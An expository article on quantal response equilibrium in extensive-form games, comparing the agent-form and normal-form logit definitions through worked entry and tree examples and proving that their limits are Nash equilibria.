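# Quantal response equilibrium in extensive-form games and its limit at Nash equilibrium

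## Game trees, Nash equilibrium and the logit choice rule

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a solution concept in game theory, a criterion for which patterns of play are stable. It modifies Nash equilibrium, in which every player picks a best reply to what the others are doing, by allowing players to make mistakes. They choose better actions more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best, and each correctly anticipates how likely the others are to choose each action. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced QRE for games in which everyone moves at once, and *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) extended it to games with a sequence of moves.

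In the logit version, which is the most common, a single number λ (lambda) controls the noise in players' choices. At λ = 0, players choose uniformly at random. As λ grows, their choices approach exact best responses, and the equilibria approach Nash equilibria. Experimenters fit λ to laboratory data. Theorists and programmers mostly care about the limit, because following the equilibria as λ grows is a way to single out one Nash equilibrium and compute it. Sequential games complicate both uses because players who sometimes err reach parts of the game that a Nash equilibrium leaves unvisited, so what they would do there matters.

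### One small tree

*Lecture 13* (Sakos, 2025) gives a small example of an extensive-form game, which can be drawn as a tree. Player 1 chooses X or Y. Player 2 sees this choice, then chooses A or B after X, or C or D after Y. The game then ends with payoffs, Player 1's listed first, of (3, 2) after X and A, (0, 0) after X and B, (1, 1) after Y and C, and (2, 3) after Y and D. Such a tree may also contain chance moves, like the deal of a card, whose outcomes are determined by fixed probabilities rather than by a player.

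A pure strategy is a complete plan of action. Player 2's plan has to cover both of the situations that could arise, so Player 2 has four plans: AC (A after X, C after Y), AD, BC and BD. Listing every plan against every plan gives the normal form of the game:

| Player 2's plan | Payoffs if Player 1 chooses X | Payoffs if Player 1 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| AC | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| AD | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
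| BC | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| BD | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The table grows quickly with the number of decision points. A player with ten decision points and two actions at each has 1,024 plans. Some of these plans may differ only at decision points that the player's own earlier moves rule out. For example, a plan may list a second move even though its first move ends the game. Merging such duplicates gives the reduced normal form.

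A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies σ, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Formally, uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy σᵢ′, where σ₋ᵢ denotes the other players' strategies. The pure-strategy Nash equilibria in the table are (X, AC), (X, AD) and (Y, BD).

Now suppose that Player 2 must reply without seeing Player 1's move. Player 2's two decision points then form an information set, a set of points that the player to move cannot tell apart. The same actions must be available at both, so C and D become A and B. Player 2 now has two plans instead of four, and the game is equivalent to one in which both players move at once. It has two pure equilibria, (X, A) and (Y, B), and a third in which each player chooses each action with probability 1/2.

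A player in a game tree can randomise with a mixed strategy, which is a lottery over complete plans drawn once before play, or with a behaviour strategy, which is a separate lottery over actions at each information set. When Player 2 can see the first move, an even lottery between AC and BD produces the same behaviour strategy as an even lottery over all four plans, with each action chosen with probability one half at each information set. Kuhn proved in 1953 that mixed and behaviour strategies can produce the same distributions over end points if the players have perfect recall, meaning that nobody forgets what they once knew or did.

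Manea, in *Extensive Form Games*, shows that without perfect recall, a mixed strategy may have no equivalent behaviour strategy. In his example, a player chooses A or B, the opponent plays L, and the player then chooses C or D without remembering the earlier choice. An even lottery between the plans "A then C" and "B then D" puts probability 1/2 on each of two paths. A behaviour strategy cannot reproduce this correlation because it randomises independently at each point. Fair coin tosses at both points, for example, put probability 1/4 on each of four paths. Everything below assumes perfect recall.

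### Threats that nobody would carry out

In the equilibrium (Y, BD), Player 1 chooses Y only because Player 2 plans to answer X with B, which would leave Player 1 with nothing. This threat is not credible, because if Player 1 did choose X, Player 2 would get 0 from B and 2 from A. The threat survives because Player 1 never chooses X in this equilibrium, so planning to answer it badly does not lower Player 2's payoff. Manea gives a starker example, in which Player 2 threatens to set off a grenade that kills both players unless Player 1 hands over $1,000. Handing over the money is also part of a Nash equilibrium.

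The standard fix is subgame perfect equilibrium. A subgame consists of a single decision point and everything that follows it, provided that no information set contains nodes both inside and outside the subgame. A profile σ is subgame perfect if its restriction to every subgame G is a Nash equilibrium of G. In the small tree, only (X, AD) is subgame perfect. The profile (X, AC) leads to the same outcome but is not subgame perfect, because C is not optimal after Y.

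Subgame perfection can fail to rule out threats that are not credible when a player cannot see an earlier move. Suppose Player 1 can stay out, for payoffs of (2, 2), or enter by route X or route Y, and Player 2 sees the entry but not the route. If Player 2 replies A, the payoffs are (3, 1) after X and (1, 1) after Y. If Player 2 replies B, both players get 0. B is worse for Player 2 on either route, yet "stay out, and B if entry occurs" is a Nash equilibrium. It is also subgame perfect, because the only subgame is the whole game. Reinhard Selten, who proposed the subgame criterion in 1965, addressed this sort of difficulty in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), conceding that "the earlier use of the word 'perfect' was premature".

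One answer, from Kreps and Wilson (1982) in *Sequential Equilibria*, is to attach to every information set a belief about how play got there, including sets that the equilibrium never reaches, and to require every choice to be optimal given that belief. The beliefs must be limits of those that Bayes' rule produces when players choose every action with positive probability. Following the definition in Xu (2025), in *ECON 6110, Microeconomic Theory III Section 13*, a strategy profile σ with beliefs μ is a sequential equilibrium if σ is optimal at every information set given μ, and (σ, μ) = lim (σⁿ, μⁿ) for some fully mixed σⁿ with μⁿ derived from σⁿ by Bayes' rule. In the entry game, no belief about how play reached the information set makes B optimal, so sequential equilibrium rules out the bad equilibrium.

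Selten's own answer was trembling-hand perfection, which requires an equilibrium to remain a best response when the other choices in the game carry some small probability of error, for at least one way of letting those errors vanish. Formally, an equilibrium σ is trembling-hand perfect if there are fully mixed profiles σⁿ → σ such that, for every n and every information set h, σ(h) is a best response to σⁿ elsewhere in the tree. The errors in σⁿ include the same player's errors at other information sets.

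Manea's *Equilibrium Refinements* (2016) illustrates trembling-hand perfection with a two-by-two game in which each player receives 1 if they choose U and L, and 0 otherwise. The pair (D, R) is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by deviating alone. It is not trembling-hand perfect, because if there is any chance that the column player plays L by mistake, the row player's expected payoff is positive from U and 0 from D. Every finite game with perfect recall has a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, and every such equilibrium is also sequential.

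Selten's condition needs only *some* sequence of vanishing errors, and it doesn't require serious mistakes to be rarer than trivial ones. A model of noisy choice can add that requirement.

### The logit response

Psychologists modelled errors in choice before game theorists did, to explain mistakes in perception. People judging which of two lights is brighter, for example, err more often when the lights are close in intensity. In 1959, Duncan Luce modelled the frequency of a choice as the ratio of its stimulus to the sum of all the stimuli. If payoffs are the stimuli, a player choosing between actions worth 3 and 1 picks the first with probability 3/4. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out that the rule breaks down for negative payoffs and that adding a constant to every payoff changes the probabilities. Adding 10 to both payoffs here changes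 3/4 to 13/24, even though the game is strategically the same.

Exponentials cure both problems. If action j has expected payoff uⱼ, the logit response chooses it with probability

pⱼ = exp(λuⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λuₖ).

A constant added to every payoff now cancels from the numerator and denominator, and the formula also works with negative payoffs. Daniel McFadden brought it into wide use in applied economics in the 1970s, for problems such as predicting which route a commuter takes. The formula can be derived from either of two quite different assumptions about the chooser.

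The assumption behind McFadden's models is that the chooser always picks the best action, but by payoffs that include a private shock. Action j is worth uⱼ + εⱼ/λ, where the εⱼ are independent draws from the Gumbel (or extreme value) distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is exp(−e⁻ˣ). Suppose that action j's own shock comes out at x. Then j beats a rival action k if the rival's shock is below x + λ(uⱼ − uₖ), which has probability exp(−e⁻ˣ · exp(λ(uₖ − uⱼ))). The shocks are independent, so the probabilities for the different rivals multiply. Weighting by the density of x, which is e⁻ˣ exp(−e⁻ˣ), and integrating gives

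pⱼ = ∫ e⁻ˣ exp(−S e⁻ˣ) dx, where S = Σₖ exp(λ(uₖ − uⱼ)).

The sum S includes k = j, which contributes 1. Substituting t = e⁻ˣ turns the integral into ∫ exp(−St) dt from 0 to infinity, which equals 1/S. Multiplying top and bottom by exp(λuⱼ) gives the logit formula. The shocks have a standard deviation of about 1.28/λ in payoff units, so a large λ means small shocks. Normally distributed shocks would give the probit model, which behaves similarly but has no formula this simple.

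The other assumption does without shocks. The chooser picks a whole probability distribution p, and values randomness for its own sake (or finds precision costly). The objective is

Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ + (1/λ)H(p), where H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ.

H is the entropy of p, which is largest when p is uniform and zero when one action has probability 1. With a multiplier m for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, the first-order condition for each action is uⱼ − (1/λ)(ln pⱼ + 1) − m = 0. Its solution has pⱼ proportional to exp(λuⱼ), which is the logit formula again. The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) sets up a closely related problem, maximising entropy subject to a minimum total payoff. There λ is the shadow price of the payoff constraint, the rate at which the maximum entropy falls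 as the required payoff rises.

Gumbel shocks and the entropy term give the same choice probabilities but explain them differently. With Gumbel shocks, each player has a definite favourite action, and the choice looks random only because other people cannot see the shocks. With the entropy term, the player actually randomises. Choice frequencies alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

After X in the small tree, player 2 gets a payoff of 2 from A and 0 from B, so under the logit choice rule player 2 chooses A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2λ)).

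| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Expected payoff given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.238 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

Under the entropy account, the logit probabilities at λ = 1 maximize expected payoff plus entropy. Choosing A for certain gives a total of 2, with no entropy. Choosing by a fair coin flip gives 1 + 0.693 = 1.693. The logit probabilities give 1.762 + 0.365 = 2.127, which is higher than both.

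Whether a value of λ implies noisy or precise choices depends on the scale of the payoffs. As Bland and Turocy note, λ has units of inverse utility, so if all the payoffs double, λ = 0.5 produces the behaviour that λ = 1 produced before.

### From noisy choice to equilibrium

In a game the expected payoffs depend on what the other players do, and they are noisy too. QRE closes the loop. For a simultaneous-move game, a logit QRE at precision λ is a profile p in which, for every player i and every action j,

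pᵢⱼ = exp(λuᵢⱼ(p)) / Σₖ exp(λuᵢₖ(p)).

Here uᵢⱼ(p) is player i's expected payoff from action j when the others play according to p. Because the same p appears on both sides, players respond to the same noisy play that their responses generate. In the more general definition given in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007), each player's payoff shocks can have any joint density, which then determines the response function. A QRE is a fixed point of the map that takes a profile of choice probabilities to expected payoffs, and those payoffs to new choice probabilities.

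Every finite game has a QRE, and the proof for the logit version is short. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that any continuous map from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. The set of mixed-strategy profiles p is compact and convex, expected payoffs vary continuously with p, and logit probabilities vary continuously with payoffs. The map from p to logit responses therefore has a fixed point, which is a logit QRE. Exact best responses jump from one action to another when a payoff difference changes sign, so existence proofs for Nash equilibrium need either a fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps or some extra construction.

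Uniqueness is a different matter. Go back to the version of the small tree in which Player 2 cannot see Player 1's move. Let p be the probability of X and q the probability of A. X pays Player 1 an expected 3q and Y pays 2 − q, a difference of 4q − 2. For Player 2, A pays 1 + p and B pays 3 − 3p, a difference of 4p − 2. A logit QRE therefore solves

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(4q − 2))) and q = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(4p − 2))).

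Uniform play, p = q = 1/2, solves these equations at every λ and is the only solution up to λ = 1. Above 1, two more solutions appear. At λ = 2 they are p = q ≈ 0.98 and p = q ≈ 0.02, already close to the pure equilibria (X, A) and (Y, B). Uniform play remains a QRE at every λ because the payoffs here are unusually balanced. In most games, the QRE moves away from uniform play as soon as λ rises above zero.

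Noise can also shift behaviour in ways that are not obvious from the Nash equilibrium. Goeree and colleagues work through a battle-of-the-sexes game in which two players each earn 0 if they choose the same action. If they choose differently, the one who picked the favoured action gets 6 and the other gets 2. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each player picks the less favoured action with probability 0.25. In the symmetric logit QRE at λ = 0.4, that probability is about 0.39, and subjects in a 1989 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues picked the less favoured action 37% of the time. The match is less impressive than it sounds, because with independent, identically distributed shocks every symmetric QRE of this game lies between 0.25 and 0.5, so the model was bound to deviate from Nash in the observed direction. The same λ predicts about 22% cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma where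 the observed rate was 20–25%, which is mildly encouraging, although there is no general reason for λ to carry over from one experiment to another.

### Where the idea came from

Equilibrium models included noise well before QRE. In 1973, John Harsanyi explained mixed equilibria by giving each player small private payoff disturbances. Each player then nearly always has a strict preference, but their choices look random to opponents. As the disturbances shrink to zero, the pattern of play approaches a mixed equilibrium of the original game. In 1989, Robert Rosenthal replaced best responses with a smooth rule in which differences in choice probability are proportional to differences in expected payoff, and looked for equilibria under that rule.

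Palfrey's memoir of his co-author, *Richard Drummond McKelvey*, traces QRE to their 1992 experiment on the centipede game. Two players take turns either to grab the larger of two piles of money, which ends the game, or to pass, which doubles both piles. In any Nash equilibrium the first player grabs at once. In the laboratory some people always passed, some grabbed at the first chance and others seemed close to random. The only clear pattern was that grabbing became more likely as the piles grew. McKelvey and Palfrey first fitted a model with altruistic players and random trembles. As they finished the paper, they realized that it would be more reasonable for the chance of a tremble to depend on how much the player would lose by it.

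Early drafts of the 1995 paper on QRE started from general response functions that increase with payoff, while the published version built on Harsanyi's payoff disturbances. The link to Harsanyi is exact in the sense that QRE is equivalent to equilibrium in a game where players have private information about perturbed payoffs, as McKelvey and Palfrey (1996) show in *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games*.

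Unlike Harsanyi's construction, QRE does not require the noise to vanish. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005), Goeree, Holt and Palfrey describe the random payoff elements as ones that "are not removed in some limit". A logit QRE is defined at a particular finite λ, without taking a limit. If a sequence of logit QREs converges as λ goes to infinity, its limit is a Nash equilibrium.

The only Nash equilibria that are also logit QREs at some finite, positive λ are those in which every player chooses uniformly at random, like the pair of fair coins in the small tree. At a finite λ every action has positive probability, so a Nash equilibrium that is also a QRE must make each player indifferent among all their actions, and an indifferent player's logit response is uniform.

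## Two definitions of quantal response equilibrium for a game tree

In a simultaneous-move game each player makes one choice, so noise can affect only that choice. In a game tree a player may have several choices, some of which may never come up. Noise could affect each choice as it arises, or the choice of a complete plan before the game starts. Both versions are called QRE, and they can lead to different Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes.

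A small entry game shows how the two definitions differ. An entrant either goes into a market (In) or stays away (Out). If it enters, the incumbent sees this and either starts a price war (Fight) or shares the market (Accommodate). The payoffs, entrant's first, are (0, 2) after Out, (−5, 0) after In and Fight, and (1, 1) after In and Accommodate. After entry, the incumbent gets 1 more from accommodating than from fighting, so the only subgame perfect equilibrium is In and Accommodate. Let p be the probability of In and q the probability of Accommodate. The entrant's expected payoff from In is q − 5(1 − q) = 6q − 5, so it stays out whenever q is below 5/6. The game therefore has many other Nash equilibria, in which the entrant stays out because the incumbent would be too likely to fight.

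### Noise at each information set

In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, McKelvey and Palfrey defined agent QRE, or AQRE. The name comes from the agent form of a game, which hands each information set to a separate agent who shares the original player's payoffs. A player with three information sets becomes three agents, each of whom chooses once and has their own noise. In the logit version, the probability of action a at information set h is

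b(a | h) = exp(λU(a | h)) / Σ꜀ exp(λU(c | h)),

where the sum runs over all the actions c available at h. U(a | h) is the expected payoff to the player moving at h from choosing a, given that play has reached h and that everyone follows the behaviour strategies b from there on. A profile b is a logit AQRE if it satisfies this equation at every information set at once.

If h contains several decision points, the player has to weigh them. Let P(x) be the probability that play under b reaches point x. Bayes' rule gives the belief

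μ(x | h) = P(x) / Σ_y P(y), with y running over the points in h,

and U(a | h) is the average of the payoffs from a at the different points, weighted by μ. Logit choice gives every action positive probability, so the denominator is never zero. Goeree and colleagues count this as an advantage over standard equilibrium analysis, which has to find beliefs for information sets that play never reaches.

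A three-player game from Selten's 1975 paper, which Hou (2026) uses as an example in *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, shows how the beliefs work. Player 1 starts by choosing L or R. After R, the move goes straight to player 3 (the short route). After L, player 2 can end the game or return the move to player 1, who can then end the game or pass the move to player 3 (the long route). Player 3 chooses between L₃ and R₃ without knowing which route play has taken. L₃ gives player 3 a payoff of 5 after the long route and 0 after the short one, while R₃ gives 3 after the short route and 0 after the long one.

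Suppose players 1 and 2 toss a fair coin at every move. Play then reaches player 3 by the short route with probability 1/2 and by the long route with probability 1/8. Given that player 3 has the move, the short route has probability 4/5 and the long route 1/5. Player 3's expected payoff is therefore 1 from L₃ and 2.4 from R₃. At λ = 1, player 3's logit response is to choose R₃ with probability 0.80.

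The payoffs U(a | h) also depend on the same player's later behaviour, which the player takes as given, noise included. When player 1 compares L with R, they have to allow for the chance that they will choose badly if the move comes back to them, because they can't commit in advance to choosing well. McKelvey and Palfrey call this "a statistical version of sequential rationality". Sequential rationality requires every choice to be optimal from that point on, whereas AQRE requires only that better choices be more likely.

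With perfect information, where players see every earlier move, backward induction gives the logit AQRE. At the last decisions in the game, the payoffs are known, so the logit formula gives the choice probabilities directly. Those probabilities determine the expected payoffs one move earlier, where the formula applies again, and so on back to the start of the tree. Each step gives only one set of probabilities, so there is exactly one logit AQRE for every λ.

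This procedure fails when information is imperfect. In Selten's game, player 3's beliefs depend on the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose their actions, which depend in turn on what player 3 is likely to do. The equations must therefore be solved simultaneously, and they may have more than one solution.

The entry game has perfect information, so it takes two steps. The incumbent compares 1 with 0, which gives

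q = 1/(1 + exp(−λ)).

The entrant compares 6q − 5 with 0, which gives

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(6q − 5))).

At λ = 2, for example, the incumbent accommodates with probability 0.881. Entering is then worth 6 × 0.881 − 5 = 0.285, and the entrant enters with probability 0.64.

### Noise in the choice of a plan

The other definition applies McKelvey and Palfrey's QRE for simultaneous-move games to the tree's normal form, in which each player chooses a complete plan instead of a single action. A plan's expected payoff is an average over the whole game, including cases where parts of the plan are never used. Each player makes one noisy choice among plans and then carries out the chosen plan without further error.

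In the entry game, each player has only two plans. The entrant's comparison is the same as before, so the equation for p does not change. The incumbent gets 2 if the entrant stays out, whichever plan it has picked. Accommodate is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 2 and Fight is worth p × 0 + (1 − p) × 2. The difference is p, so

q = 1/(1 + exp(−λp)).

The incumbent responds to a payoff gap of 1 in the agent form, but in the normal form that gap is multiplied by the probability of entry.

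The same thing happens in any tree. Take an information set h after which player i has no more moves, and two plans that differ only there, one choosing a and the other c. The plans give the same payoff unless play reaches h, so the difference between them is

ρ(h) × [U(a | h) − U(c | h)].

Here ρ(h) is the probability that the other players and chance make the moves needed to reach h. Player i's own earlier moves don't enter ρ(h), because the comparison is among plans that already head for h. Among those plans, the probability of a at h is therefore

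b(a | h) = exp(λρ(h)U(a | h)) / Σ꜀ exp(λρ(h)U(c | h)).

This is the agent formula with precision λρ(h) instead of λ. The less likely the other players are to let play reach h, the closer a player in the normal form comes to choosing at random there.

Hou reaches the same weighting by rewriting the normal-form definition in terms of sequences, the strings of actions a player can take along a path through the tree. The payoff of each sequence includes the probabilities that chance and the other players make the moves needed to reach an outcome. Hou uses sequences to reduce computation, since their number grows in proportion to the size of the tree, while the number of plans can grow exponentially.

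In Selten's game with fair coins, play reaches player 3 with probability 5/8, so the conditional payoff gap of 1.4 shrinks to 0.875, and the probability of R₃ at λ = 1 falls from 0.80 to 0.71. Chance moves have the same effect as opponents' moves. If a card player is equally likely to hold any of thirteen cards, their precision when deciding how to play a particular card is at most λ/13, even if the decision is easy.

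The two definitions differ in the entry game because AQRE uses payoffs conditional on reaching the information set, while normal-form QRE uses payoffs averaged over the whole game. Splitting players into agents does not cause the difference, since each player moves only once and the agent form therefore has the same payoff table as the normal form. The definitions agree when ρ(h) = 1 at every information set and no player moves twice, as in a simultaneous-move game. The entrant moves first, so ρ(h) = 1 at its information set and its equation is the same under both definitions.

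### Two paths through the entry game

At λ = 0 both definitions give uniform play. The table shows how the solutions change from there as λ rises. The last column is the incumbent's precision in the normal form, λp.

| λ | Agent QRE: In | Agent QRE: Accommodate | Normal-form QRE: In | Normal-form QRE: Accommodate | λp in the normal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
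| 1 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |

The agent path ends at In and Accommodate, the subgame perfect equilibrium. The normal-form path ends at Out, with an incumbent who would accommodate with probability 1/2 if entry occurred. This is a Nash equilibrium, because entering would give the entrant an expected payoff of −2, and the incumbent's plan doesn't affect its own payoff when the entrant stays out. It isn't subgame perfect, because after entry the incumbent would do better to accommodate for certain.

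Along both paths, the probability of In falls at first as λ rises from zero, because In has an expected payoff of −2 against uniform play. In the agent form, this fall does not affect the incumbent, whose probability of accommodating depends only on λ. That probability passes 5/6 at λ = ln 5, about 1.61. For larger λ, entering has a higher expected payoff than staying out, and the probability of In, which had fallen as low as 1/3, is above one half and rising.

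In the normal form, the incumbent has less reason to choose carefully as entry becomes rarer. It keeps choosing almost at random, so entering remains a bad choice, and entry becomes rarer still as the entrant's precision grows. Once q is close to 1/2, p is roughly exp(−2λ). This shrinks much faster than λ grows, so λp, the incumbent's effective precision, goes to zero. Even as λ goes to infinity, λp never exceeds about 0.16 on this path, and the incumbent's probability of accommodating peaks at about 0.54.

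It is odd that Fight remains, since Accommodate is never worse for the incumbent and is strictly better if the entrant enters. An incumbent who best responded exactly would never choose Fight if entry had any positive probability. But a logit response depends on the size of the loss, and here the loss from Fight shrinks too quickly for the growing λ to offset.

This result depends on the size of the entrant's loss from a fight, which is 5. If the entrant lost only 1, entering would break even against an incumbent who fights half the time. Since the incumbent accommodates at least half the time under either definition, the entrant would then enter at least half the time. The normal-form precision λp would be at least λ/2 and would grow without bound, so both definitions would lead to In and Accommodate. Even with the original payoffs, additional solutions to the normal-form equations appear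 just below λ = 3. One of them approaches In and Accommodate, but the path from uniform play doesn't lead to it.

The effect of reach probability also does not always change the moves that players actually make. In the small tree from the start, when player 2 can see the first move, both the agent path and the normal-form path lead in the limit to player 1 choosing X and player 2 answering with A. The paths differ in what player 2 plans to do after Y, where D is the better action. At λ = 2, player 2 chooses D after Y with probability 0.98 in the agent form but only 0.56 in the normal form, and the agent path leads to D while the normal-form probability falls back to 1/2 as Y becomes rarer. In the entry game, the careless planning is for a move that the entrant would otherwise want to make, so it changes the outcome.

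The agent path's result is an instance of a general theorem, stated by Turocy (2010) in *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria*, that every convergent sequence of agent QREs has a sequential equilibrium as its limit. The theorem concerns only the limit, and choice probabilities can change direction on the way there. In the agent form, the entrant's choice probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and then rises to 1. Goeree and colleagues found a similar reversal in a four-move centipede game, using a version of Luce's ratio rule that raises payoffs to the power λ. At low precision, players in the first three positions grab the money less than half the time, because a noisy opponent may well pass and leave them a larger pile. As precision rises, everyone comes to grab the money at the first opportunity.

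### A player's own later choices

Besides reach probability, the definitions differ in a second way when the same player moves more than once, even with no opponent and no chance move. Suppose a lone player can stop and receive 1, or continue and then choose between 2 and 0.

This example uses λ = 1. In the agent form, the player's later self picks the better option with probability 0.881, so continuing is worth 1.762. The earlier self compares this with the payoff of 1 from stopping and continues with probability 0.68. In the normal form, the player chooses among three plans worth 1, 2 and 0, with logit weights e, e² and 1. The two plans that continue have a combined probability of 0.76. Given that the player continues, the better option again has probability 0.881, because ρ = 1 here.

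The extra willingness to continue comes from adding the weights of two plans. Their sum, e² + 1, is the weight of a single option worth ln(e² + 1) = 2.127. Under the entropy account of logit choice, the excess over 1.762 is the entropy of the later choice. The normal-form player adds this entropy to the value of continuing, whereas the agent-form player treats the later noise only as a source of lost payoff.

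The answer also depends on the choice of normal form. The full normal form lists Stop twice, once for each later choice that stopping makes irrelevant. Treating these duplicates as separate plans lowers the probability of continuing from 0.76, its value in the reduced normal form, to 0.61. The entry game has no duplicates, so this choice does not affect its result.

Entropy also explains the factor ρ(h) in another way. The entropy of a lottery over reduced plans is a sum over the player's information sets, where each term is the entropy of the choice at that set multiplied by the probability that the player's own earlier moves lead there. In the player's objective, payoffs are multiplied by the same probability and also by ρ(h). The own-move probability cancels when the player compares actions at h, and ρ(h) remains. A more precise choice at h therefore reduces entropy by the same amount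 however likely the others are to let play reach h, but the player benefits from that precision only if they do.

Computer scientists call this weighted sum dilated entropy. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, proved that adding it to the objectives of a two-player zero-sum game gives the QRE of the reduced normal form, meaning that both produce the same distribution over end points. Their proof starts at the bottom of the tree. It replaces an action and the final choices that can follow it with a list of the possible combinations, and shows that the solution induces the same behaviour before and after. Repeating this step up the tree turns it into a list of plans.

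The result is useful because it avoids listing every pure strategy. In the one-card poker game that Ling and colleagues study, each player has 2²⁶ pure strategies, or about 67 million. They describe their solution as slightly different from McKelvey and Palfrey's definition for extensive-form games. Calling the difference slight is reasonable for zero-sum games, where all Nash equilibria have the same value and the two definitions therefore agree in the limit on the game's value. But in the entry game, which is not zero-sum, the choice of definition determines whether the entrant enters. The definitions can also disagree in this way in games covered by Hou's sequence formulation, which allows any number of players as long as they have perfect recall.

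### What kind of noise each definition describes

It is tempting to say that the normal form suits noise that arrives before play and the agent form suits noise that arrives during it. Timing alone doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the incumbent has private feelings about price wars, which it learns before the entrant moves. If these are feelings about actually fighting, the incumbent experiences them only if entry occurs. It then compares

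p(1 + ε_A/λ) with p(0 + ε_F/λ),

where ε_A and ε_F are the Gumbel shocks to Accommodate and Fight. The probability p appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves q = 1/(1 + exp(−λ)). This is the agent equation, although the incumbent knew its shocks from the start.

To get the normal-form equation, the shocks have to attach to the plans themselves and count in full even if the entrant stays out. The incumbent then compares

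p + ε_A/λ with ε_F/λ.

Here ε_F makes more sense as an error in evaluating the plan, or as carelessness in drawing it up, than as a taste for fighting, because the incumbent receives it even if no fight occurs. A firm that considers entry very unlikely might put little effort into planning its response, and the plan might then recommend almost anything.

This interpretation also requires the plan to be binding. If the entrant did enter, the incumbent's managers would presumably reread the chapter, now with a whole unit of payoff at stake, but normal-form QRE does not let them reconsider. It suits players who commit themselves in advance, such as someone who writes a bidding program and leaves it to run, a principal who sends a delegate with fixed instructions, or an experimental subject who fills in a response to every possible move before learning which one the opponent made. The agent form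 is more natural for players who make each decision when they reach it and make their mistakes then.

The agent form (AQRE) fits errors better than it fits changing tastes, at least when a player moves more than once. Consider again the player who can stop for 1 or continue to a choice between 2 and 0. If the later shocks are real payoffs, the player should take into account that she will see them before choosing. With λ = 1 and shocks adjusted to have mean zero, continuing is then worth 2.127, the same as in the normal form. Under AQRE it is worth only 1.762, because the shocks belong to the later agent and the earlier agent cares only about the original payoffs. That value is correct if the shocks are mistakes, since they then add nothing to the player's payoff. Normal-form QRE gives the right value for changing tastes in this one-person example, but in a game with opponents it brings back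 the dependence on reach probability, which such tastes would not produce.

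## What logit equilibria converge to as the noise vanishes

The noise in a logit QRE, which can represent mistakes or private tastes, shrinks as λ grows. McKelvey and Palfrey proved in 1995 that in a simultaneous-move game, any limit of these equilibria as λ goes to infinity is a Nash equilibrium. In the agent form of a game tree, the limits are sequential equilibria, which is a stronger guarantee. Neither result rules out limits in which players use weakly dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

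### Every limit is a Nash equilibrium

Dividing the logit probability of one action by that of another cancels the denominators. Taking logarithms leaves the form that Bland and Turocy use for computation:

ln(pᵢⱼ / pᵢₖ) = λ[uᵢⱼ(p) − uᵢₖ(p)].

The log-odds between two actions equal λ times the difference in their expected payoffs. If one action's expected payoff is 0.1 lower, that action is 0.37 times as likely as the other at λ = 10 and 0.00005 times as likely at λ = 100.

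If the precisions λₜ go to infinity and a sequence of logit QREs pₜ at those precisions converges to a profile p*, then p* is a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, some player i would give positive probability in p* to an action j even though another action k paid more against p*, by an amount d > 0. Expected payoffs are continuous in p, so for all large enough t, k would beat j by at least d/2 against pₜ. The log-odds of j against k would then be at most −λₜd/2, and the probability of j at most exp(−λₜd/2). This bound goes to zero, which contradicts the assumption that j has positive probability in p*.

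Every sequence of probability profiles in a finite game has a convergent subsequence, so the theorem implies that at least one Nash equilibrium is a limit of logit QREs. Since a QRE exists at every λ by Brouwer's theorem, this also proves that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. The argument still holds if players have different values of λ, as long as each player's λ goes to infinity.

Conversely, every strict Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is their only best reply, is a limit of logit QREs as λ grows. Near such an equilibrium, every alternative is worse by at least some fixed amount, so for large λ, logit responses to nearby profiles put nearly all their weight on the equilibrium strategies. The response map therefore sends a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium into itself, and by Brouwer's theorem that neighbourhood contains a QRE.

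Mixed equilibria are usually limits too. The log-odds equation can be written uᵢⱼ(p) − uᵢₖ(p) = (1/λ) ln(pᵢⱼ/pᵢₖ), which becomes the indifference condition for a mixed Nash equilibrium when 1/λ is zero. For almost all payoff tables, the solution changes smoothly as 1/λ rises slightly above zero, so every Nash equilibrium of such a table is a logit limit. Exceptions require payoff ties, which are common in game trees because two plans that differ only at an unvisited information set earn the same payoff.

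### How much a player could still gain

At a finite λ, players in a logit QRE usually make some avoidable mistakes. The entropy derivation of the logit rule puts a ceiling on what these cost. A logit response p maximises expected payoff plus (1/λ)H(p). Choosing the best action, m, for certain would yield uₘ with no entropy, so

uₘ ≤ Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ + (1/λ)H(p) ≤ Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ + ln(K)/λ,

because the entropy of a choice among K strategies is at most ln K. No player can gain more than ln(K)/λ by deviating.

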